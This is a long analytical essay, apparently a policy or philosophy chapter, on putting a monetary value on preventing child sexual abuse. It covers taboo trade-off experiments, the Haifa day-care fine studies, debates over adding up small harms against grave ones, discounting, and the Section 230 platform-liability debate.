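Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two children, but worse of him when he was choosing between a child and money. Even when he paid for the transplant, which most people consider right, participants were more than twice as outraged if he had hesitated first. Their outrage score after he hesitated, 3.43, was still below the middle of the scale and close to the scores for a carefully considered choice between the two boys. They were far more outraged when he refused the transplant than when he hesitated and then paid for it.

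The results on Kelman's prediction are more surprising. Participants who had read about the choice between Johnny and money were more willing to help a campaign for organ donation than those who had read about two sick boys (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues found something similar when they asked students from campus political groups to judge deals such as buying votes, body organs and adoption rights. Both liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against auctions of adoption rights if asked after judging these deals (5.68 and 5.46) than if asked before (4.35 and 4.48).

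In the short run, seeing a price on something sacred seems to have made people more eager to defend it. Tetlock and colleagues call this "moral cleansing", though they accept that the stories may simply have made the need for help look greater. The participants only said what they would do, and they faced these trade-offs once. Kelman worried about people who face them constantly, such as officials who work with unit costs, and the experiments did not test the effect of repeated exposure.

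These experiments give a good reason to be wary of outrage. The hospital's equipment might also save children, so a manager with $1 million ought to think before spending it. If the public punishes careful thought, managers and ministers will learn to hide it. Outrage also varied with politics. The students' average outrage rating was 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food or a house, but the libertarians hardly minded the taboo deals and the socialists disliked even many of the ordinary ones. There were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Anyone who thinks the outrage is correct still has to give a reason for it, as Radin did for rape.

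Experiments by Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, help to explain the reaction. They found that how difficult a choice feels does not always match how upsetting it is. They suggest that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because people refuse to trade it. A minister who has to divide a budget among several kinds of grave harm cannot refuse so easily.

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, ran two experiments in which people in the Netherlands chose between policies, one on health insurance and one on organ transplants. Some insurance options had lower premiums but more patient deaths. Economists normally assume that people add up the good and bad features of each option and pick the best total. Smeele and colleagues subtracted a penalty from that total whenever choosing an option meant giving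 up something sacred for something ordinary, and estimated the size of penalty that best fit people's choices. They found an aversion to taboo trade-offs in both experiments, though it was strong in some groups and absent in others.

In one experiment, estimated willingness to pay for saving a patient's life was about 3.5 times higher under the usual model than under the model with the penalty. A survey about preventing child abuse could have the same problem, because part of the estimated sum might reflect a dislike of trading children's safety for money rather than the value of preventing abuse. If analysts used the whole sum as a unit cost, they could overstate what people would pay for the prevention itself.

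According to Smeele and colleagues, giving up lives to save money breaks the taboo, but spending money to save lives does not. Officials can use a unit cost to argue for a new law or against it, so the £98,000 that seems unobjectionable in support of a law would look much worse as a reason to reject one.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that money can weaken a moral rule comes from day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. Six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine in the fifth week and dropped it at the start of the seventeenth, while the other four never had one. The fine was 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least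 ten minutes late.

| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Two explanations fit this result. Parents who had felt an obligation to the teachers may have come to think they were buying extra childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve morals. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. The small fine gave them reason to believe that nothing worse would follow.

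*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres with the same fine, and lateness rose again. This time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Lateness increased most among the families who had been late most often at the start. The second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but the same two researchers ran it in much the same setting.

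A French town got the opposite result when it fined parents for picking up their children late. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, introduced the fine at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained that lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the drop, but comparing one year with the next cannot show which of them mattered or rule out other causes.

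Online survey experiments have also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. People who read about a similar day-care centre said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. People may predict their own behaviour badly, so their answers are weaker evidence than what real parents do. The evidence as a whole suggests that a small fine sometimes weakens an obligation, and the effect depends on the fine's size, its design and the reasons given for it.

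None of this is evidence that a unit cost encourages abuse. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that lateness is a very mild offence with a mild penalty and certain detection, and they expect a very large fine would have stopped it. Someone who abuses a child commits a grave crime, usually in secret, and risks prison. The Haifa parents also paid the fine themselves, so it changed the terms of a choice they made every afternoon, whereas an abuser does not pay the Home Office's £98,000 and probably doesn't know about it.

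The closer comparison is with a school, church or company that sets money aside for abuse claims. Its managers might come to see the payments as all they owe, as some parents may have seen the 10-shekel fine. If the Haifa results apply to them, abolishing the payments later might not restore their sense of obligation. The French scheme suggests that a better safeguard is to raise the penalty with the seriousness of the failure and reserve a sanction that no payment can avoid, such as a ban on working with children.

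## Can small gains to many people outweigh a grave injury to one?

Suppose either ten people each get a cut 1 cm deep or one person gets a wound 10 cm deep. The total depth is the same, but the ten people need stitches and the one person may die. In *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, Chapman (2012) similarly compares five people in pain with one person whose pain is five times as great as each of theirs. The choice is between reducing how many people suffer and reducing how badly someone suffers.

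Cost-benefit analysis adds up harms to different people, so it needs a way to handle this difference. An analyst could try scoring deeper wounds much higher. In the table, harm grows with the square of a wound's depth.

| Wounds | Total depth | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| One wound of 10 cm | 10 cm | 100 |
| Ten cuts of 1 cm | 10 cm | 10 |
| 100 cuts of 1 cm | 100 cm | 100 |
| 101 cuts of 1 cm | 101 cm | 101 |

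The ten cuts now count for a tenth as much as the deep wound, which is far more plausible, but 101 cuts still outweigh it. If harm grew with the cube of depth, the deep wound would score 1,000, and 1,001 cuts would outweigh it. Enough shallow cuts will outweigh a deep wound under any formula that gives each cut the same score above zero and the wound a finite score. Measuring severity properly therefore doesn't settle whether officials should add up harms to different people.

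### One pound from everyone

Suppose officials value preventing a case of child sexual abuse at £300,000, which is close to the Home Office's unit cost for modern slavery. A programme that would spare 200 children would then be worth £60 million. If the government funded it by taking £1 from each of 60 million people, its cost would equal its benefit, so the abuse of 200 children would count the same as a loss that hardly anyone would notice. At £1.01 each, the programme would cost more than it was worth, and officials who followed the calculation would let the abuse happen.

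Money differs from wounds in ways that make this result look even worse. Losing £60 million would ruin almost anyone, but the same loss does very little harm when 60 million people share it, and a deep wound can't be shared out like that. People can also insure their money, and a government that wrongly takes £1 can pay it back, but no payment undoes abuse. A calculation that only adds up pounds gives the same total whether one person loses £60 million or 60 million people lose £1 each, so it leaves out most of the benefit of spreading the loss.

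The £60 million may instead come out of the roads budget. If road repairs prevent one death for every £2 million, protecting the 200 children then means that 30 more people die. The £1 example is an objection to weighing abuse against small savings for taxpayers, but it does not show that a minister should refuse to weigh abuse against deaths.

### The case for adding everything up

Full aggregation is the view that small benefits to enough people can outweigh a large benefit to each of a few. According to Kelleher's *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (2014), most consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, accept this view, while most other moral philosophers reject it.

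The philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the view that enough mild headaches would be worse than one person's death. The argument climbs from small harms to large ones:

1. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle.
2. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle.
3. Similar steps lead up to mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death.
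4. These comparisons carry over from one step to the next. If the headaches are worse than the sprains, and the sprains are worse than the broken ankle, the headaches must be worse than the broken ankle too.
5. So enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. They could say that one death is worse than any number of mutilations, but Norcross asks whether anyone can believe it is worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe. They could also deny the fourth step. In reply, Norcross imagines a tram driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

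The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized a more extreme example, arguing that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends this view with a version of Norcross's argument. It starts with one person suffering in scalding water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it would be worse for 100 people to suffer in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people to suffer at 199.98 degrees. Repeating this step eventually leads to a vast number of people in mildly uncomfortable water, which by this reasoning is worse than the original torture.

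It takes 9,000 of these steps to reach an uncomfortably hot bath of 110 degrees, and by then the number of bathers would be a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. A smaller number might be enough, but the argument doesn't give one. It shows at most that *some* number of small harms outweighs a grave one, which is no reason to believe that 300,000 people losing £1 each is as bad as the abuse of one child. Someone can accept full aggregation and still think £300,000 is much too low.

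A commenter on the post objected that no number of dust specks could amount to torture, because the brain treats a speck as background noise, while torture breaks down the whole person. This explains why nobody with a speck in the eye experiences anything like torture, but full aggregation does not claim otherwise. The commenter still has to say at what temperature hot water becomes so bad that no number of people in slightly cooler water could together suffer a greater harm.

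Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. They will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, so they may be wrong to feel sure that no number of dust specks could matter more than torture. This is fair, but it also casts doubt on many of the prices used in cost-benefit analysis. In Mark Cohen's survey on crime, for example, households offered similar amounts whichever crime the interviewer named.

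### Refusing to add

Critics say that adding up well-being treats people as interchangeable. *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter in an online introduction to utilitarianism, illustrates the complaint with Connie, who has enough anti-venom for only one of two poisoned people. She is as indifferent about whom to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. She seems to have missed that whoever dies loses something that the other person's survival does not replace.

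John Taurek's 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* went much further. Taurek imagines having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of living. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Each of the fifty would lose only their own life, and in his view that loss is no greater because others die too.

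Taurek argues that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine: "Suffering is not additive in this way." He suspects that people mistakenly react to fifty individuals in pain as though one person were in pain fifty times as intense. *When it comes to pain, do the numbers count?* (2016) quotes a similar passage from C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that when two people have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain.

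Taurek and Lewis are right that nobody feels the total of different people's pain. But a dentist who has time for two patients has a reason to treat each of them, and it is hard to see why the second patient's toothache should stop counting when the dentist has to choose between treating both and treating someone else.

Chapman sets out a related argument that several critics have made. Suppose saving Xavier is exactly as good as saving Yvonne. If the number of people saved doesn't matter, saving Xavier is also as good as saving both Yvonne and Zak. Then saving Yvonne alone is as good as saving both of them, which is clearly false, because saving both also helps Zak and leaves nobody worse off. Taurek could reply that he doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse overall, only as better or worse for someone. That reply makes his view consistent but gives a minister little help in choosing between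 programmes.

Taurek's view also gives little support to people who want preventing abuse to come before smaller concerns. He opposes adding up small harms, but he does not require anyone to prevent the greatest harm instead. He thinks a bystander with no special duties may save one person's arm and let another person die.

Another way to avoid adding up gains and losses across people is to compare people two at a time and always prevent the largest loss to any individual. Chapman shows that this rule can rank one policy above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The table adapts one of his examples and gives each person's well-being under three policies.

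| Policy | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Blue | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Green | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Between Red and Blue, the largest loss would be Harriet's 7 points under Red, so a minister who followed the rule would choose Blue. Between Blue and Green, the largest loss would be Tom's 7 points under Blue, so the minister would choose Green. Between Green and Red, the largest loss would be Dick's 6 points under Green, so the minister would choose Red. The minister would therefore reject every policy in favour of another.

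### Scanlon and limited aggregation

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a moral principle must be justifiable to each person it affects. Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* quotes Scanlon's view that whether a principle is justifiable depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it. On this view, sixty million taxpayers can't combine their complaints about losing £1 each, and a child's objection to being abused is far stronger than any one taxpayer's objection.

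This explains what seems wrong with the £1 calculation better than Taurek does. But it does not easily explain why a rescuer should save five people instead of one, since all six have equally strong objections to being left to die. Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon's solution to this problem fails, and offers a different justification for adding claims together that still starts from individuals. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon still finds the idea of justifying actions to others appealing, but writes that building a specific moral theory on it "may well have been" a mistake.

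Limited aggregation tries to keep what is attractive in both approaches. Harms to many people may outweigh a harm to one, but only if they are close enough to it in severity. Frances Kamm gave an early version, and Alex Voorhoeve developed the one that philosophers now discuss most. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, set out his method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help.
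2. A claim is stronger if help would improve the person's life more, and if the person would otherwise be worse off.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
4. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

On this view, saving 1,000 people from paraplegia can matter more than saving one from death, but no number of mild migraines can.

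Voorhoeve's explanation starts from what people are morally permitted to refuse to give up for others. Someone can permissibly refuse to lose both legs to save a stranger's life, so the loss of legs can count against a death. Mild migraines don't count, because it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid one. By the same test, it would be wrong to keep £1 if giving it up would spare a child from abuse, so the 60 million losses of £1 don't count. A cancer patient's claim does count, because the patient is permitted to refuse to give up life-saving treatment. A minister could therefore weigh child protection against cancer care, but not against a tax cut of £1 per person.

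Kamm thinks small benefits sometimes should not count, even as tie-breakers. In her example, a doctor can save only one of two dying people, and saving the first would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

### Do people's judgements fit these theories?

Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 people and found that most of these judgements are widespread. Participants tended to add up harms that were close in severity, refused to let minor harms outweigh a grave one, and agreed with Kamm about the sore throat. But their views on which harms to ignore did not significantly match their views on when people may put themselves first. Voorhoeve's explanation may still justify limited aggregation, but it doesn't seem to be why most people find the view attractive.

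Philosophers' examples are usually about death, and judgements about death might not apply to abuse or money. *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) tested other harms. In the first experiment, 546 people read about Peter, who sees a runaway trolley heading for five miners. In one version he can pull a lever to divert it towards one miner, and in another he can push a large miner into its path. In the second experiment, a faulty camera is about to show five naked sauna users on the internet, and Peter can switch to a camera that shows one other person or push someone in front of the lens. Gold and colleagues varied what would happen to the people exposed.

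| Harm to each person | Not wrong to redirect the danger | Not wrong to push |
|---|---|---|
| *Mine:* death | 85% | 18% |
| *Mine:* loss of legs | 86% | 23% |
| *Mine:* broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| *Mine:* severe bruising | 83% | 14% |
| *Mine:* damaged belongings | 92% | 70% |
| *Sauna:* death | 64% | 20% |
| *Sauna:* job loss | 70% | 43% |
| *Sauna:* loss of £10,000 | 78% | 33% |
| *Sauna:* extreme emotional distress | 50% | 22% |

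Participants judged bruises much as they judged deaths, but most thought it fine to push one rucksack in front of the trolley to save five. They were also less willing to redirect emotional distress onto someone than to redirect a financial loss, and their answers about distress did not differ significantly from their answers about death. Gold and colleagues suggest that people may apply different moral standards to economic and personal harms. That fits the idea that the distress caused by abuse differs from a financial loss.

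The experiments do not show how people would trade injury against money, because the one person and the five always faced the same kind of harm. Gold and colleagues describe an experiment by John Mikhail that comes closer. A bystander could save $5 million of railway equipment from an oncoming train by diverting the train towards a man, who would die. None of the participants thought this permissible. But the bystander kills someone, whereas a minister who declines to fund a programme fails to prevent abuse by others, which people may judge less harshly.

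### Objections to limited aggregation

Critics complain that nobody has said exactly which harms are close enough in severity to a grave one to count against it. Kneer and Viehoff cite the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who argues that officials cannot turn limited aggregation into policy unless they know which harms count and how many lesser harms equal a greater one. It is hard to say where the line falls between losing £1, which is clearly too small to count against a child's abuse, and losing one's home, which might be large enough. But even a vague line can exclude losses of £1.

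A second problem arises when a policy has effects of very different sizes, as most real policies do. Patrick Tomlin imagines a rescuer who can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairments, and who narrowly favours the ten. One person facing a mild impairment is then added to the dying person's side, and a billion people facing mild impairments are added to the other. On some versions of limited aggregation, a mild impairment counts when it competes with severe impairments but not when it competes with a death. The rescuer should therefore count the one added person, ignore the billion, and switch to the dying person's side. Defenders have since proposed more complicated rules that avoid this result, but some of these rules give up Kamm's judgement about the sore throat.

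In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Derek Parfit raised a problem about repeated choices. Suppose a community of just over a million people can spare one member a year of pain, but only if it gives up the chance to spare everyone else one minute of the same pain. Sparing the one person seems right. But if the community makes the same choice once for every member, each person avoids one year of pain and endures more than a million minutes of it, which is about two years, so everyone suffers about a year more than if the community had made the opposite choice each time.

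It does not follow that the first choice was wrong. But defenders of aggregation reply that each choice has the same effects regardless of the others, so it is hard to see why only the later ones should be wrong. The argument is a useful warning about budgets. One programme may cost each taxpayer £1, but a thousand such programmes would cost each of them £1,000, which a poor family would notice. Officials who ignore the small loss from each decision could impose a large total loss without weighing it.

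Repetition is also a problem for full aggregation if the losses keep falling on the same person. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) notes that repeatedly applying an aggregation rule can justify a severe sacrifice by one individual for the benefit of many. Both problems are reasons to consider how a whole series of decisions affects each person.

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, presents a different difficulty. A ship's captain has enough medicine for one island. Without it, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Suppose a lost arm is serious enough to weigh against a death, and a lost finger is serious enough to weigh against a lost arm but not against a death. Limited aggregation then favours B over A, C over B, and A over C.

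Fog prevents the captain from seeing which two islands the ship can reach. There are three equally likely possibilities:

| Nearer island | Farther island | Island that limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | A | A |

Under limited aggregation, the captain should sail to the farther island wherever the ship is, but the people there have a stressful wait. Each island is equally likely to be the nearer one, so all the islanders would vote for a captain who sailed to the nearer island instead, because they would have the same one-in-three chance of rescue without the wait.

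Defenders of limited aggregation must decide whether to judge a policy by each person's chances beforehand or by what eventually happens to people. Suppose a country has 10 million children and rejects a programme that would have spared 200 of them from abuse. Before anyone knows which children will suffer, the average child faces an extra risk of 1 in 50,000. Afterwards, 200 children have suffered a grave harm. A gain of a few pounds might count against the small risk, but it can hardly count against the abuse itself.

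### Risks that everyone accepts in advance

Supporters of aggregation argue that it can be in everyone's interest to accept a small risk of a grave harm. Kowalczyk describes a shipwreck that leaves one passenger facing death from thirst on a desert island and all the others facing migraines on a less dry one. A rescuer can bring water to only one island. If the rescuer goes to the desert island, the passenger there gets a migraine instead of dying, so everybody has a migraine. If the rescuer goes to the other island, one passenger dies and the rest are fine.

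Suppose a million passengers don't know which island they are on, and each can choose between having a migraine for sure and taking a one-in-a-million risk of death. Many would sensibly take the risk, as people do when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. The value of a statistical life is based on choices like this.

Norcross points out that societies already accept some deaths for the sake of small benefits to many people. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross thinks that if most people are right to accept some deaths in return for faster journeys, they can't dismiss without argument the idea that enough headaches could outweigh a death.

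People don't judge small risks very consistently. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses another of Norcross's examples, in which five million people in a city each face a small risk of dying from poisonous gas. It suggests that people exaggerate a risk like this but treat an equally small one as zero when the story is different. A parent's willingness to accept a small risk of abuse might depend just as much on how an interviewer described it.

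More seriously, the argument works only if everyone gains in advance. Suppose all 200 cases of abuse would happen among 2,000 children in particular institutions. If the government refuses to fund the programme, each of these children faces an extra risk of 1 in 10 and all the other children in the country face none, so no child faces the average risk of 1 in 50,000. For the 2,000, saving £1 is nowhere near worth the extra risk.

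Taurek saw this problem in the case of a coastguard ship that can evacuate only one end of a volcanic island. He agreed that the islanders might all accept a policy of saving the larger group if none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, because the policy would give each of them the best chance of rescue. But if most people live in the north, the few in the south know that the policy will usually leave them behind, so they have no reason to think it gives their lives equal weight. In a blog post, MacIver (2015) adds that the people who suffer for the majority's benefit often belong to one group that the majority finds convenient to pick on repeatedly.

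Norcross denies that it matters morally whether anyone can identify the victims. It is just as wrong for a governor to have a handful of people bombed without learning who they are as to have them killed from a list of names. Many people, however, react differently to victims they can identify. *Playing with Trolleys* found that people's willingness to divert a danger from a larger group depended partly on whether it might harm their relatives or other identifiable people.

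Norcross is right that abuse is just as serious when nobody yet knows the child's name. But the argument from advance risk still fails in the example of the institutions because the risk is so unequal, and it would fail even if no official ever learned the names of the 2,000 children.

Children also have no say in the risks that adults accept for them. Norcross raises this point about roads, where many of the victims are children, and doubts that their parents' agreement is an adequate answer. He uses it to show that people already accept deaths among those who never chose the risk. Someone could just as well conclude that road policy should protect children better. Parental agreement is an even weaker answer for abuse, because the adult who accepts the risk for a child is sometimes the abuser.

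## Who bears the cost when a calculation accepts the harm?

When officials decide that protecting children costs too much, the children suffer the harm. Suppose checking users' ages would cost a messaging service £60 million a year and spare 1,000 children from sexual abuse. If officials value the harm to each child at £45,000, the benefit is £45 million, and a rule requiring the checks would fail a cost-benefit test.

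Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, going without the checks is better because the company could pay every child £45,000 and still be £15 million better off. But the test does not require the company to pay them anything.

| | Checks | No checks, children compensated | No checks, no compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | −£60 million | −£45 million | £0 |
| Children | £0 | £0 | −£45 million |
| **Total** | **−£60 million** | **−£45 million** | **−£45 million** |

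The last two columns have the same total, so the test ranks them equally, even though the children receive £45,000 each in one case and nothing in the other. The £0 for the compensated children is also doubtful, because it is correct only if £45,000 makes up for the abuse.

Defenders of the test reply that gains and losses even out over many decisions. This is plausible for road schemes, where a driver who loses from one may gain from the next, but the gains from later policies cannot undo a child's abuse.

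### What families can pay and what they would accept

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose two families face the same 1 in 1,000 risk that someone will abuse their child. One can spare £200 to remove it and the other £2,000. Dividing each payment by the risk gives the same abuse a value of £200,000 in the first family and £2 million in the second. Governments usually avoid this by using one average figure for everyone, as they do with the value of a statistical life. But the average still reflects what adults would pay, since children have no money of their own.

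If children are entitled to safety, the company should have to buy their families' consent to the risk, so the analyst should ask how much money the families would accept. Asking what families would pay for protection makes sense only if the company is entitled to run its service without checks. An analyst who uses willingness to pay therefore assumes that children are not already entitled to safety.

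Willingness to accept is difficult to use because a parent who would refuse any sum in effect sets an infinite price, which would outweigh every possible benefit. Yet parents accept very small risks of abuse when they send a child to a football club or a sleepover, so their price for a small risk must be finite. An analyst could therefore use willingness to accept for small, widely spread risks, but it would give no usable figure for a policy that exposed a few children to a high risk. Officials should treat the lack of a figure as a warning about the policy.

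### Discounting harm that lasts for decades

Discounting reduces the value given to the later effects of abuse, while most of the cost of prevention falls in the present and is counted in full. The table shows the present value of £100,000 of harm that occurs thirty years from now.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | UK rate for life and health | £64,000 |
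| 2% | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | £55,200 |
| 3% | US guidance of 2003, lower rate | £41,200 |
| 3.5% | UK general rate | £35,600 |
| 7% | US guidance of 2003, higher rate | £13,100 |

The American discount rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for analysing regulations. The Biden administration revised it in 2023 and cut the main rate to 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and bring back the 2003 version, under which agencies normally report results at both 3% and 7%. At 7%, almost eight people with depression thirty years from now count the same as one person with depression today.

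The usual justification for discounting is that money can grow. If someone invests £13,100 at 7%, it will be worth about £100,000 in thirty years and could pay for the survivor's treatment and lost wages. This is a good argument if somebody makes the investment and gives the survivor the proceeds. Otherwise, it is another case in which the people who gain could compensate the person harmed but don't.

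Discounting is easier to defend for money than for suffering. A thirty-year delay after the abuse doesn't make a year of depression at 41 any less bad for the person who has it. The UK's lower discount rate for health partly reflects this, but over thirty years it still removes more than a third of the value placed on the harm.

### Who pays for abuse online

Giles and colleagues divided their estimate of the cost of online-only child sexual abuse among those who bear it. The columns show their low, middle and high estimates of the number of victims.

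| Cost per victim | 162 victims | 1,350 victims | 32,948 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borne by victims | £34,740 | £34,740 | £34,740 |
| Government, in cash | £2,135 | £590 | £395 |
| Government, in staff time and other resources | £8,665 | £8,540 | £6,680 |
| Charities | £275 | £270 | £215 |
| **Total** | **£45,815** | **£44,140** | **£42,030** |
| **Victims' share** | **76%** | **79%** | **83%** |

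The victims' £34,740 consists of £23,190 for emotional harm and £11,550 for lost output. Government bears between 17% and 24% of the total. This slightly understates government's share, because some of the lost earnings would have gone to it in tax. It is also uncertain how many victims suffer this much. Giles and colleagues warn that many children who receive a sexual approach online come to no harm, and that the worst-affected victims may be overrepresented in the research.

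The estimate counts only the costs borne by victims, charities and the state, the groups that did least to cause the abuse. It leaves out what companies whose services the abusers used spend on safety, and what some abusers lose when they are fired or imprisoned.

### Why doing nothing can look cheapest

A finance ministry that cared only about public money would ignore the £34,740. It might also ignore most of the police costs, since officers with fewer abuse cases would investigate something else and still draw their salaries. Counting only cash, the ministry would value preventing a case at between £395 and £2,135, less than 5% of the total.

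The result is worse for a policy that uncovers abuse already under way. Suppose a government trains teachers to recognise signs of abuse, and more children get help as a result. Police investigate, social workers step in, and some abusers go to prison. In the Home Office's estimate for contact abuse, which Giles and colleagues set out item by item, these responses cost an average of £29,875 per victim:

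- Safeguarding: £17,800
- Police: £8,625
- Prison: £3,085
- Courts: £365

The average includes many victims whom no agency ever hears about, so a case that comes to light probably costs much more. Health care, the main public cost that early help might reduce, averages only £1,545. Judged by public spending alone, the training loses money whenever it brings a case to light, and spending is lowest when a child never tells anybody. The Home Office's assessment of mandatory reporting had the same imbalance, because it priced the costs but not the benefits.

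Including the victim's losses changes the result. The Home Office estimates harm and lost output at £57,535 per victim. A response that costs £29,875 breaks even if it prevents just over half of the victim's losses and health care costs. That is hard to achieve when the abuse has already gone on for years, but the calculation excludes other children the same abuser might have harmed.

In principle, analysts would be right to leave out response costs, because the state already owes every victim an investigation, and a government that fails to discover a crime has not saved the money it should have spent on it. But detectives' time is limited, so a police force planning its budget still needs to know how many extra cases to expect.

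### Online platforms and legal immunity

Economists' standard reply to the complaint that victims bear the costs is that whoever causes the harm should pay for it. They argue that companies pay nothing for the abuse they cause, and that charging them a realistic price would protect children better than refusing to set one.

Online platforms are the main test of this reply. Leary (2026) testified to a Senate committee, in *From the Courtroom to Congress*, that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 29.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2024. About 546,000 reports concerned people enticing children online. Victims can sue the abusers, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, makes it much harder to sue the platforms.

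The law responded to a 1995 New York ruling that the internet company Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it had screened other posts for offensive language. Congress feared that companies would stop screening, so it protected those that remove offensive material in good faith and barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. Leary (2025), in *Children's Safety in the Digital Era*, argues that Congress meant this as limited protection within a law designed to shield children, and that courts then expanded it into nearly complete immunity.

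Humeston explains in *The Price of Protection* that platforms can still face federal criminal charges despite Section 230, and that a 2018 law allows some claims over sex trafficking. California has since made platforms liable for failing to remove child abuse images and for knowingly helping people to exploit children commercially. Humeston thinks Section 230 overrides the rule on removing images but not the rule on commercial exploitation.

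*How to Fix Section 230*, by law professor Danielle Citron, describes sites that earn advertising income from intimate images posted without consent, while the victims lose jobs, friends and the confidence to speak in public. A physical business that made it easy for customers to stalk people could be sued, but a website that does the same often is not. Citron credits her colleague Ken Abraham with the point that "a no liability rule means that victims bear the costs alone".

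Suppose a safeguard costs a platform £1 million and would spare 100 children from abuse, with the harm to each child valued at £45,000. The safeguard is worth £4.5 million to society. If nobody can sue, it saves the platform nothing, and a company that cares only about profit will not buy it. If every victim could recover £45,000, buying it would save the company £3.5 million after its cost. But if only one victim in ten wins, the company expects to pay £450,000 in compensation, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it again will not buy it. Each successful award would have to be ten times as large to give the company the same incentive as full compensation.

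Even a careful estimate of the harm's cost does little good if the company responsible has almost no chance of having to pay it. A child may not disclose abuse for decades, the evidence may be gone, and few families can pay for years of litigation. The amount that affects a company's decisions is therefore the award multiplied by the chance of ever having to pay it.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators* argues on economic grounds that the law should often hold a business liable for harm by others if the business can prevent that harm at the lowest cost. It proposes a duty of care requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable illegal acts by users. A platform that followed certified moderation standards could usually have a lawsuit dismissed early. Citron also wants a duty of care, but with specific obligations written into the law,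 and would remove immunity entirely from sites that deliberately encourage or solicit intimate privacy violations, stalking or harassment.

### The case against liability

Liability can shift harm onto other people who did nothing wrong. In *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 case Humeston describes, an appeals court reasoned that a company would struggle to investigate every complaint about its users' posts. If it faced liability each time it left something up, it would find it safer to delete whatever anyone complained about, including its users' lawful speech.

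Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), by the site's editor Mike Masnick, objects to lawsuits that blame a platform's design instead of its content. Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same endless scrolling and automatic recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm must come from what users post. Every website has to decide how to arrange posts, and if each decision can lead to a lawsuit, small forums may close because they can't afford the legal fees that Meta can.

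The example works better for addiction than for sexual exploitation. A feature that suggests children's accounts to adult strangers can be dangerous regardless of what anyone has posted, because it puts an abuser in contact with a child. But the worry about small forums applies to both harms. In a later post in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, Masnick argues that the law's main value was to end baseless lawsuits at the earliest stage. Even a company that would eventually win may be unable to afford the trial.

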